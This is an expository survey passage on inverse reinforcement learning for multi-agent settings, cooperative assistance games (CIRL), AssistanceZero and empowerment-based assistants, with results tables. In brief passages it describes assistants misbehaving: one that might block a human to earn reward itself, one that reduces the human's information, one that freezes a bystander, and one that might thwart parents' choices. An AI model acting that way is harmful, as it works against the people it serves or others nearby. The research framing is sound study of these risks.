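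Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard, but checking payoffs against a known one can be much easier. For a broad class of single-move games, one algorithm gets within ε of a solution in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². For Markov games the bound is still polynomial, but it is proportional to 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε multiplies it by 1,024 and the bound is of little practical help.

The method assumes that the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium, and it needs a formula for the payoffs in which only some parameters are unknown. Without that formula, payoffs of zero would explain any observed policies, as a constant reward does for a single agent. For Markov games, the method also needs a simulator that returns rewards and their derivatives. Goktas and colleagues point out that even then the true parameters are generally not identifiable. An extension of their method predicted Spanish electricity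 prices better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. This is weak evidence that it found the right payoffs, because wrong payoffs can also produce good forecasts.

MAMQL (multi-agent marginal Q-learning) does not use discriminators. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) train one value function per agent, which gives the value of each of that agent's actions averaged over the other agents' policies. They assume that every agent chooses its actions from a Boltzmann distribution over these averaged values. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's value gives the average reward for that action. Finally, they fit a full reward function that matches these average rewards, but many reward functions have the same averages, as in the pennies example.

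Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated environments. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point, or purple gems for 6 if both stand on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked they make soup together, and in the driving task four cars cross a junction.

| Policies | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
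| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Single-agent Q-learning method, extended to joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Multi-agent AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

Multi-agent AIRL did very badly here, and other researchers also had trouble with the single-agent version. All the experts were simulated, and Haynam and colleagues warn that human biases may not fit the Boltzmann model.

As tested, multi-agent AIRL and MAMQL run trial policies in the environment during training. This rules them out for much animal research, where nobody has an accurate simulator. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that uses only recordings. The method assumes that an agent's reward depends on the state it arrives in, and writes that reward as a weighted sum of learned features. For each action, it estimates how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter from then on,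 averaged over what the agent believes the others will do. It then fits the weights so that recorded actions score higher than the alternatives.

In principle, MA-UITD does not impose an equilibrium, because a researcher could specify that each agent holds mistaken beliefs or thinks only one step ahead about its rivals. In the published experiments, however, each agent's beliefs match the others' recorded behaviour. Agents that make Boltzmann choices based on correct beliefs about each other are, by definition, in a quantal response equilibrium, so these experiments do assume an equilibrium.

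| Method | Assumption about the players | What it needs besides recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent AIRL | Unique stochastic best response equilibrium | An environment for trial runs |
| Min-max optimisation | Nash equilibrium | A payoff formula with unknown parameters; for Markov games, a simulator with derivatives |
| MAMQL | Boltzmann choices given the others' average behaviour | A finite set of actions and, in the version tested, an environment for trial runs |
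| MA-UITD | Boltzmann choices given beliefs, which match the others' behaviour in the published tests | Rewards that depend on the state reached |

Zhang and colleagues compared MA-UITD with two of these competing methods on a cooperative task (Spread), a competitive one (Push) and a version of Gems. The table gives the linear correlation between learned and true rewards on held-out episodes.

| Method | Spread | Push, adversary | Push, other agent | Gems |
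|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent AIRL | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| MA-UITD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

MAMQL's rewards are almost unrelated to the true ones here, although Haynam and colleagues had reported that it recovered rewards 3 to 300 times more accurately than its competitors, as measured by squared error. In a task where most steps earn nothing, a reward function that always predicts about zero has a small squared error but no correlation with the true rewards, which may explain part of the conflict. MAMQL's policies on Gems were still fairly good, earning 2.59 per agent against 3.58 for the experts, so successful imitation is not evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

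The Gems data in this comparison were half fully cooperative play and half fully competitive play, a mixture that no single equilibrium describes. Half of the gems the experts collected were purple. The share was 51% for MAMQL's policies and 45% for MA-UITD's, but multi-agent AIRL's policies never collected a purple gem. Like multi-agent AIRL, MAMQL assumes a single equilibrium, so that false assumption alone cannot explain why multi-agent AIRL failed.

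Zhang and colleagues then applied MA-UITD to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to earn a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become the leader and the other the follower. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their position in the arena, and the followers' on being close to their partner. The difference at close range was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but nobody knows the mice's true rewards, and the researchers had allowed the inferred rewards to depend only on the two positions and the distance between them. Followers also had a practical reason to stay close, since they earned nothing unless they ended up in the leader's zone. The method should treat that benefit as part of the long-run value of following rather than as a reward for closeness, but it can do so only if its reward features capture what happens in the zone.

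## Setting up a cooperative game between a person and an assistant

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes the learner one of the players, a robot that shares the human's reward but does not know it at first. In the methods covered so far, the demonstrators may respond to each other, but the learner does not take part in the interaction.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. The last column of the table shows each part of the game in their example, where a robot helps someone make paperclips and staples.

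| Part | Meaning | Office-supply example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states | Paperclips made, staples made and the round number |
| A^H | The human's actions | Make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| A^R | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The transition rule, given both actions | Add the human's items in the first round and the robot's in the second |
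| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ, which only the human sees | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward that both players receive | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The prior over starting states and θ, which both players know | Nothing made yet, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, meaning no discounting |

The game begins with a starting state and θ drawn at random from the prior. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's actions. Both receive the reward, but the robot cannot see it, because its policy may depend only on past states and actions. If it could see the reward, it would often work out θ at once. Two paperclips earn 2θ, so a reward of 0.98 would mean θ = 0.49.

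A *policy pair* consists of one policy for each player. The optimal pair has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the prior.

In CIRL, the robot tries to maximise the human's reward, which is defined over the whole state they share. If the human wants coffee, the reward is for states in which the human has coffee, so the robot tries to get coffee for the human rather than for itself. This objective stays the same throughout the game. As the robot learns about θ, it updates its estimate of what the human wants and changes its plans to match.

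The human and the robot both get more reward if the robot knows θ, so the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, without either behaviour being programmed in. In 2014, Fern and colleagues had already studied an assistant that infers a hidden goal, but they modelled the human as part of the environment, so the human in their model had no incentive to teach. Economists study a related problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee with different interests. In CIRL, the robot shares the human's reward, so it can act against the human's interests only because it doesn't know θ.

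### Why the robot's belief is enough

The robot interprets the human's actions, and the human chooses them with that interpretation in mind, so the two policies depend on each other. In general, a team whose members each have private information faces a *decentralised POMDP*, in which each member may need beliefs about the others' beliefs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces the difficulty to the point where a second agent acts on something the first cannot see, so that the first can no longer plan using only a belief about the state of the world. General algorithms for these problems take doubly exponential time.

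CIRL is easier because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a construction that Nayyar and colleagues published in 2013. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step:

1. The coordinator gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ, and gives the robot a single action.
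2. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
3. The coordinator sees that action and rules out every θ for which the rule listed a different one.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cooking game. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). In each turn, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The coordinator might tell the robot to prepare meat, and tell the human to prepare bread if the goal is a sandwich or tomatoes if it is soup. If the human then prepares bread, the coordinator knows that the goal is a sandwich. If the coordinator had told the human to prepare bread for either meal, the same action would have revealed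 nothing about the goal.

As in the courier example, what the assistant can learn from the human's action depends on the human's whole policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games.

The coordinator is a single agent with a hidden state (s, θ), so its problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ| possible hidden states. The coordinator can reproduce any policy pair by issuing the matching rules and actions. The two players can also carry out any coordinator plan without a real coordinator, because each of them sees everything the coordinator would see. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), which published the paper, thought this part of the proof was wrong or unclear, since the coordinator's instructions include a rule that only the human can apply. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a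 fuller version that removes the difficulty, in which the robot runs the coordinator's calculation and carries out only its own part.

An optimal plan for a POMDP needs only the current belief, not the history behind it. The coordinator can see s, so its belief concerns only θ and is the same as the robot's. It follows that some optimal pair has this form:

- The robot chooses its action from the state and its belief about θ.
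- The human chooses an action from the state, the robot's belief and the true θ.

The human can work out the robot's belief, having started from the same prior and seen the same events.

The reduced problem can still be very large, because the coordinator chooses among |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R| instructions at each step. The cooking game has 4² × 4 = 64 instructions with two recipes and more than four million with ten. Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the human's rules, which makes larger games solvable.

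### Paperclips and staples

The office-supply game is small enough to solve by hand, and it shows why a human might not want to demonstrate like an expert. The human makes two items, the robot watches and then makes its own batch, and the game ends.

Because the reward is linear in θ, the expected reward of a batch equals its reward at θ = m, where m is the mean of the robot's belief about θ. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m), fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 90m. The robot's best choice is therefore fifty of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

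Now suppose the human ignores the robot and makes the two items with the highest total value. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. This expert makes staples if θ is below 1/2 and paperclips if it is above. At 1/2 all three choices are worth the same, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the expert makes one of each.

A robot that expects such an expert will respond as follows:

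- After two staples, θ could be anything from 0 to 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, so the robot makes 90 staples.
- After one of each, θ must be 1/2, so the robot makes 50 of each.
- After two paperclips, the mean is 3/4, so the robot makes 90 paperclips.

This is IRL followed by planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that IRL is the robot's best response to a human who demonstrates as if the robot did not exist. But a human who knows how the robot will respond faces a different choice, because the two items also determine the robot's batch.

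| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, the expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.90. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 in the first round but gets a batch worth 50, which raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

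One of each is the human's best choice whenever 51 is at least as large as both other totals:

- 92(1 − θ) = 51 gives θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.
- 92θ = 51 gives θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

Between these values the human should make one of each, whereas the expert does so only at 1/2. The robot's best responses stay the same when it takes the new policy into account. After one of each, the mean of its belief is still 1/2, and after two staples it is about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still best. Each player's policy is now a best response to the other's, which Hadfield-Menell (2021) calls a *pedagogic equilibrium*.

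Expert demonstration is therefore not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects an expert. But the average gain in this game is tiny. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and the robot earn 69, and the teaching human and the robot earn about 69.27. If the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be only 69.28, so teaching captures nearly all of the possible gain.

Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities. In this game it does. If the human, like the robot, could make 90 of one item or 50 of each, the robot could learn exactly which batch to make from the human's own best batch, and the human would have no reason to make a different one.

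### Expert and instructive demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a navigation task where both players have the same moves, and found that teaching made a large difference. The human first steers the robot around a grid, starting from the middle, while the robot learns. The robot then steers itself from a random cell. The reward in each cell is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point on the grid and fading with distance. The robot knows the features but not their weights θ, which it infers with maximum-entropy IRL.

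The researchers compared two simulated humans. The expert takes the path with the highest reward, which usually means going straight to the best spot and staying there. The instructive human chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the path's total for each feature, so the first term is the reward along the path. φ_θ is the totals the robot would expect from a human with weights θ, and η sets how much the human cares about matching them. Because maximum-entropy IRL matches these totals, a path with totals close to φ_θ leads the robot towards the right weights. In the illustrated example, the instructive human visits both high-reward areas, while the expert visits only one.

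They ran both humans on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights for each number of features. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Demonstration | Regret, 3 features | Error in inferred reward, 3 features | Regret, 10 features | Error in inferred reward, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With 10 features, the instructive demonstrations cut the regret by 73% but the error in the inferred reward by only 13%. The robot had learned enough to act well on this grid, but the reward it inferred was still mostly wrong and might not transfer to a different grid.

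These results probably overstate how much teaching helps in practice. The robot saw only one demonstration from one starting point, which put the expert at a disadvantage, as one NIPS reviewer suspected. Several expert demonstrations from different cells would have shown the robot more of the grid. The instructive human also knew exactly which algorithm the robot was running, and no real people took part.

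A follow-up test varied how rational the robot expects the human to be, using a parameter λ that plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann model. Regret with instructive demonstrations was lowest for intermediate values of λ. At λ = 0, the robot expects random behaviour, so it learns nothing from any path. If λ is very large, it expects a perfect path, but many different weights share the same perfect path, so the human can't show the robot which weights are right. At intermediate values, each set of weights has its own expected mixture of features, which the human can imitate. The human in this test was not noisy at all, so the robot learned best with a less accurate model of the human.

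### What the game assumes

The guarantees for an optimal pair depend on four assumptions:

- The human knows θ, and θ stays the same throughout the game.
- Both players know the prior, and it is correct.
- Both players see the state and each other's actions.
- Both players follow their halves of the same policy pair.

A film viewer who has not yet discovered that they like thrillers does not know θ, but CIRL would treat each of their choices as if they knew it.

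One of the NIPS reviewers found it strange that both players know a prior distribution over θ, since the human could simply choose θ, and suggested reading the prior as the robot's initial belief. This makes the prior easier to interpret, but the human must still know that belief to predict what the robot will conclude from each action. If the belief gives the true θ a probability of zero, teaching cannot raise it.

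If the players see different parts of the state, the human has private information besides θ, and the assistant's belief about θ may no longer be enough for optimal play. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies such games and defines a behaviour in which the assistant takes an action that leaves the human less informed about the state. This behaviour cannot arise when both players see the full state.

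Coordination is the most demanding of the four assumptions. The coordinator's plan specifies both players' actions, but an engineer can program only the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the reduction assumes "we can effectively program both actors to follow a set coordination policy". They call this "clearly infeasible in reality", although they say it might help in training people to teach better. They left to future work the question of how two independent players could arrive at matching policies.

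One problem in the office-supply game is that a reversed code is also an equilibrium. In this code, the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips. A human who knows that the robot reads the code this way does best by using it, and the robot does best by reading it as the human means it.

| Human's code | Robot's reading | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 69.27 |
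| Reversed | Reversed | 68.28 |
| None (expert) | Ignores the human and makes 50 of each | 51.5 |
| Normal | Reversed | 24.80 |

If the players use different codes, they earn less than half of what they would if the robot ignored the human. In this game they could avoid the problem by both working out that the normal code earns slightly more, but that isn't always possible. Hadfield-Menell (2021) describes a robot that will later have to decide whether to cross lava, and a human who must show it what to do in a place without lava. Several demonstration paths are equally good, so the human can use the choice of path to signal "lava is fine" or "avoid lava". Either assignment of paths to meanings is optimal if both players use it, so they can't work out from the game alone which one to use.

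In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the players learn to coordinate through a shared code over many short rounds. θ can change from round to round and the players need no prior, but the assistant sees the reward after each round, which CIRL does not allow. The paper gives separate learning algorithms for the human and the assistant, which together achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward from the best fixed policy pair, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

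The human's algorithm plans for both players, carries out the human's half and rarely changes the plan, which gives the assistant time to adapt. Halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the players agree beforehand on which sequences of human actions stand for which assistant policies. The assistant can use any algorithm that adapts quickly enough. But the guarantee holds only if the human follows the prescribed algorithm, so it does not solve the problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised.

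Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, avoid the need for a code by having the learner commit to a policy first. In their main example, a human tries to reach a target in a maze, and the learner can unlock doors but does not know where the target is. The learner announces which doors it will open, and the human then takes the best route through the resulting maze, or a Boltzmann-noisy version of it. The learner finds out more by opening different doors in each episode, without any teaching by the human, much as a learner can narrow down a reward by watching a demonstrator in several environments. The method works well only if the learner's choices greatly affect where the human can go, and the human has to know the learner's whole policy before each episode.

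## Computing what the assistant should do

The coordinator construction turns a cooperative game into an ordinary POMDP with a very large number of actions. Each action is an instruction that pairs a robot action with a rule giving the human's action for every possible θ. If the human has 5 actions and θ has 10 possible values, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 rules. If the robot also has 5 actions, the coordinator chooses among nearly 49 million instructions at each step. Adding an eleventh value of θ would multiply that number by five.

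### Working out the human's choice from the robot's plan

Malik and colleagues removed the rules from the search. In their method, a robot plan consists of an action to take now and, for each action the human might take, a plan for the remaining steps. A human who knows θ and the robot's plan can calculate the value of each of their own actions, so the algorithm can calculate those values too. It calculates 50 values per plan, one for each combination of the 10 possible values of θ and the 5 human actions, instead of searching through 9,765,625 rules.

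The algorithm works backwards from the last step. The value of plan σ in state s, where s now includes θ, is

V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ max Q(s, a^H, σ)

The maximum is over the human's actions, and Q(s, a^H, σ) is the expected value of what follows if the human takes action a^H and the robot responds as planned. This modifies the Bellman update, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

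In the office-supply game at θ = 0.49, for example, the human's best response to the robot's plan is to make one of each, so the algorithm records a total of 51 for this plan and moves on to the next θ.

Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal, and that each step of the exact algorithm needs less time and memory by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. They timed it on the cooking game with two ingredients:

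| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

More human actions still make planning harder, because the robot's plan needs a response to each of them. If the human and the robot have five actions each, there are 5 one-step plans, 5 × 5^5 = 15,625 two-step plans and about 5 × 10^21 three-step plans, although the algorithm can discard plans that are never the best. For larger games, Malik and colleagues applied the same idea to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. With four ingredients and four recipes, this version earned an average of 0.63 out of 1 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for the standard search.

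The update also allows for imperfect humans by replacing the maximum with an average of the Q values, weighted by the probability that the human takes each action. This works with any model of the human in which these probabilities depend only on the Q values. For a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 0.1, the probability of making one of each at θ = 0.49 is 45%, and the plan's value falls from 51 to 48.3. But because the Q values include the robot's planned response, the method still assumes that a human who chooses carelessly understands what the robot will do.

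In one solution to the cooking game, a human who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn. The robot infers "sandwich" because a human who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. In simulations with four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human used such signals, even if the human chose noisily. When the human ignored the robot, the success rate was about 70% for a rational human and 40% for a noisy one.

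### Planning with 10^400 possible goals

The modified update still has to visit every θ, which is impossible in the building task that *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses to test assistance games on a larger scale. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. θ is the blueprint of the house, which only the human can see, and there are more than 10^400 possible blueprints. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

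Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human before they train the assistant. A human with a fixed policy is part of the environment, so the assistant faces a single-agent POMDP with no rules to list. The drawback is that, unlike the human in CIRL, the simulated human does not adjust its signals to how the assistant interprets them. Their paper cites the original work on CIRL to justify a human policy that depends only on the state and θ, but the optimal human policy in that work also depends on the robot's belief.

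Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even with a fixed model of the human. An assistant trained with PPO built none of the house, probably because most of its early placements were wrong and it learned to place nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for correct placements, raised its share of the house to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could earn the reward itself.

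Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can look ahead because it has the rules of the game, whereas an assistant has to predict both the human's next action and the reward. AssistanceZero's network therefore takes the history of play and produces four outputs:

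- the probability of each block type in each cell of the blueprint
- the probability of each possible human action
- a probability for each assistant action, which guides the search
- an estimate of the future reward

Predicting the blueprint cell by cell takes 1,100 × 10 probabilities instead of one for each of 10^400 houses. To choose an action, the program runs many simulations of the following kind:

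1. Pick an assistant action, favouring those with high estimated value, those the network recommends and those the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities and work out the next state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted blueprints.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new situation, then use the network's estimate of future reward to update the values of the actions that led there.

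The program is more likely to take actions that the search has tried more often. During training, the simulator has the true blueprint and the human's actual actions, so it can correct predictions of both.

If the network assigns probability p to stone in an empty cell, placing stone there has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. Below that, the assistant usually does better to work elsewhere or wait for more evidence.

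A cloned human model working alone completed 70.8% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8%, the human model needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the benefit came from training with search, not from extra computation during play. A version of the assistant without memory built nothing useful, because inferring the blueprint requires the history of the human model's actions.

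### Building the human model

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, who worked alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player as assistant in the other half. They compared eight human models of three kinds. Two models act close to optimally, one of them with added randomness that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three are behaviour clones trained on the recordings. The other three use piKL, a tree search guided by a clone, to pursue the blueprint in a human-like way. The table shows the two near-optimal models and the versions of the others that used all the recordings. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

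| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal with noise | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Near-optimal | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The clone predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulate. Adding search corrects the pace with little loss of accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The assistants trained with near-optimal human models did worst. This result is a reason for caution about using Boltzmann rationality as a default, although the comparison included only one noisy model, and another level of noise might have fitted people better.

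They used the clone with search to compare AssistanceZero with two other kinds of assistant. One works like code autocomplete. It predicts the human's next action without seeing the blueprint, and takes that action if the predicted probability is high. The other is the same model, trained further to imitate the experienced player.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
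|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero cut the human's work by 27%. But the imitation assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero trained in a simulator that could check its guesses against the blueprint, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the assistance game itself.

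After a practice round, sixteen people then each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The order varied between participants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±0.3 to ±0.5. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

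### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that it will find a good policy. The guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues apply to a simpler game of T short rounds. In each round, the assistant replies to one human action and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

Their measure of success, *assistance regret*, compares the players with the best fixed policy pair, chosen with hindsight. A policy pair here is a rule from θ to human actions and a rule from human actions to replies. For a factor α between 0 and 1,

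α-assistance regret = α × (total for the best fixed pair) − (total the players earned)

Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 600. With α = 1, the regret is 900 − 600 = 300. With α = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632, the factor in the guarantee, the regret is 569 − 600 = −31. The players can therefore have no regret in this sense and still earn a third less than the best pair.

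Over T rounds, the regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), or T^(1/2) if the players share a code in advance, ignoring logarithms. For 10,000 rounds, these terms are 1,000 and 100, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round. But the full bounds include factors that depend on the number of actions. With five actions per player, and assuming the hidden constant is 1, the first bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about two trillion rounds, and the second until about 260 million. The algorithms may learn much faster in practice, but the proof does not guarantee that they will.

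The factor 1 − 1/e comes from the structure of the assistant's policy, which is a table with one reply for each human action. A human with a given θ picks the row that gives the highest reward. Adding a good row helps less if the table already has good rows. Efficient algorithms for problems with this kind of diminishing returns can guarantee 1 − 1/e of the best result.

To see why the best table can be hard to find, imagine a listener who is in one of six moods and has two buttons to press. The assistant assigns a playlist to each button:

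- Playlist A suits moods 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Playlist B suits moods 1, 2 and 5.
- Playlist C suits moods 3, 4 and 6.

An assistant that starts with the most widely useful playlist picks A, then adds B or C, and serves five moods, whereas B and C together would have served all six. This is a small case of the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that any coverage problem can be written as an assistance game, so an efficient learning algorithm that guaranteed a larger fraction would give an efficient randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and RP would equal NP. This limit applies to the hardest games, and many small ones are easy to solve exactly.

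Preferences may change in any way from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is settled before play begins. A listener who tires of a playlist because the assistant keeps choosing it violates this condition. If preferences can react to play, no learning algorithm can do well in every game. With five human actions and at least six possible preferences, in some games the players lose at least a third of a point per round compared with the best fixed pair.

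A person also seems very unlikely to run the algorithm that the guarantee requires of the human, so the result is more relevant to two programs than to a person with an assistant.

### Helping without inferring a reward

All of these methods need a model of how the human chooses or a procedure for the human to follow. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) avoids inferring the reward. Its example is a powered exoskeleton for walking. The wearer adjusts their gait to save effort, and the device measures the movements but not the effort.

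Let x be the person's action, u the helper's action and f(x, u) a cost that only the person can feel. The helper repeats three steps:

1. Announce a straight-line response to the person's action, passing through the current pair (x, u).
2. Wait while the person adjusts x to reduce the cost, given that response.
3. Take the new pair as the starting point and choose a line with a different slope.

For example, let the cost be (x − 3)² + (u − 2)². If the helper starts at u = 0, the person chooses x = 3, with a cost of 4. The helper then commits to u = x − 3. The person moves to x = 4, which makes u = 1 and lowers the cost to 2. Next, the helper commits to u = 5 − x. The person moves back to x = 3, which makes u = 2 and lowers the cost to zero. The helper has found the best pair of actions without learning the cost. The cost can't rise if the person optimises exactly, because the person can always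 keep the current pair. The helper needs to vary the slope, since repeating u = x − 3 would have left the pair at (4, 1).

Isa and colleagues proved that the gap between the expected cost and its minimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, down to a floor set by the noise in the person's behaviour. The proof assumes that the cost is smooth and gets steep enough away from the minimum (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition). The second assumption rules out, for example, a wearer who settles into a comfortable gait when a very different one would take less effort. A steeper response speeds up learning but amplifies the noise, according to a poster by Isa (2026). The poster also reports tests with 80 people, ten for each of eight starting points.

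The method converged consistently in these tests and in a pole-balancing task with a simulated partner. An earlier study, *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), gave its participants a cost function to minimise, so the researchers could check the result. Such a check is usually impossible when the cost comes from the person's own preferences.

The helper doesn't need a list of possible rewards, a prior or a β, but it ends up with a pair of actions and no reward function. So if the ground changes from pavement to sand, it can't replan as the learner in the corridor could, and has to repeat the process with the wearer. The mechanism can also work against the person. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) found that people adapted to a machine's policy as they would to any other constraint, which gives an advantage to a machine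 with its own objective.

Another approach is to increase the person's empowerment, their influence on what happens next. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed this for cases with too many possible goals to list, and tested it with people steering a simulated vehicle. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure empowerment by the mutual information between the person's current action and later states, which is how much knowing the action helps predict those states. If a person is equally likely to choose either of two doors and both lead to the same room, the mutual information is zero. If an assistant unlocks a second room so that each door leads to a different one, it becomes one bit.

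Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a Boltzmann-rational person a minimum average reward across all the reward functions the person might have. They assumed these functions are uniformly distributed, so the result guarantees little about any particular person's goal. They then compared their method with others in the cooking game Overcooked, where higher scores are better, using a model trained to imitate human play as the human partner.

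| Kitchen layout | Empowerment (Myers) | Reward inference | Empowerment (Du) | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The reward-inference assistant did no better than random in two of the three kitchens, so these results are only weak evidence of how empowerment compares with a good reward-inference method such as AssistanceZero. Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of parents, who have fewer options for holidays than couples without children. An assistant that maximised their options might have tried to stop them having a child.

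Helping one person can reduce someone else's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 small grid layouts with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a randomly acting assistant. It was lower in 27 to 56% of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49 to 96% when the assistant inferred the user's goal, depending on the assistant's abilities. They counted any reduction, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance might produce one in about half of the layouts. The 96% figure, well above that, occurred when the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, which it did repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

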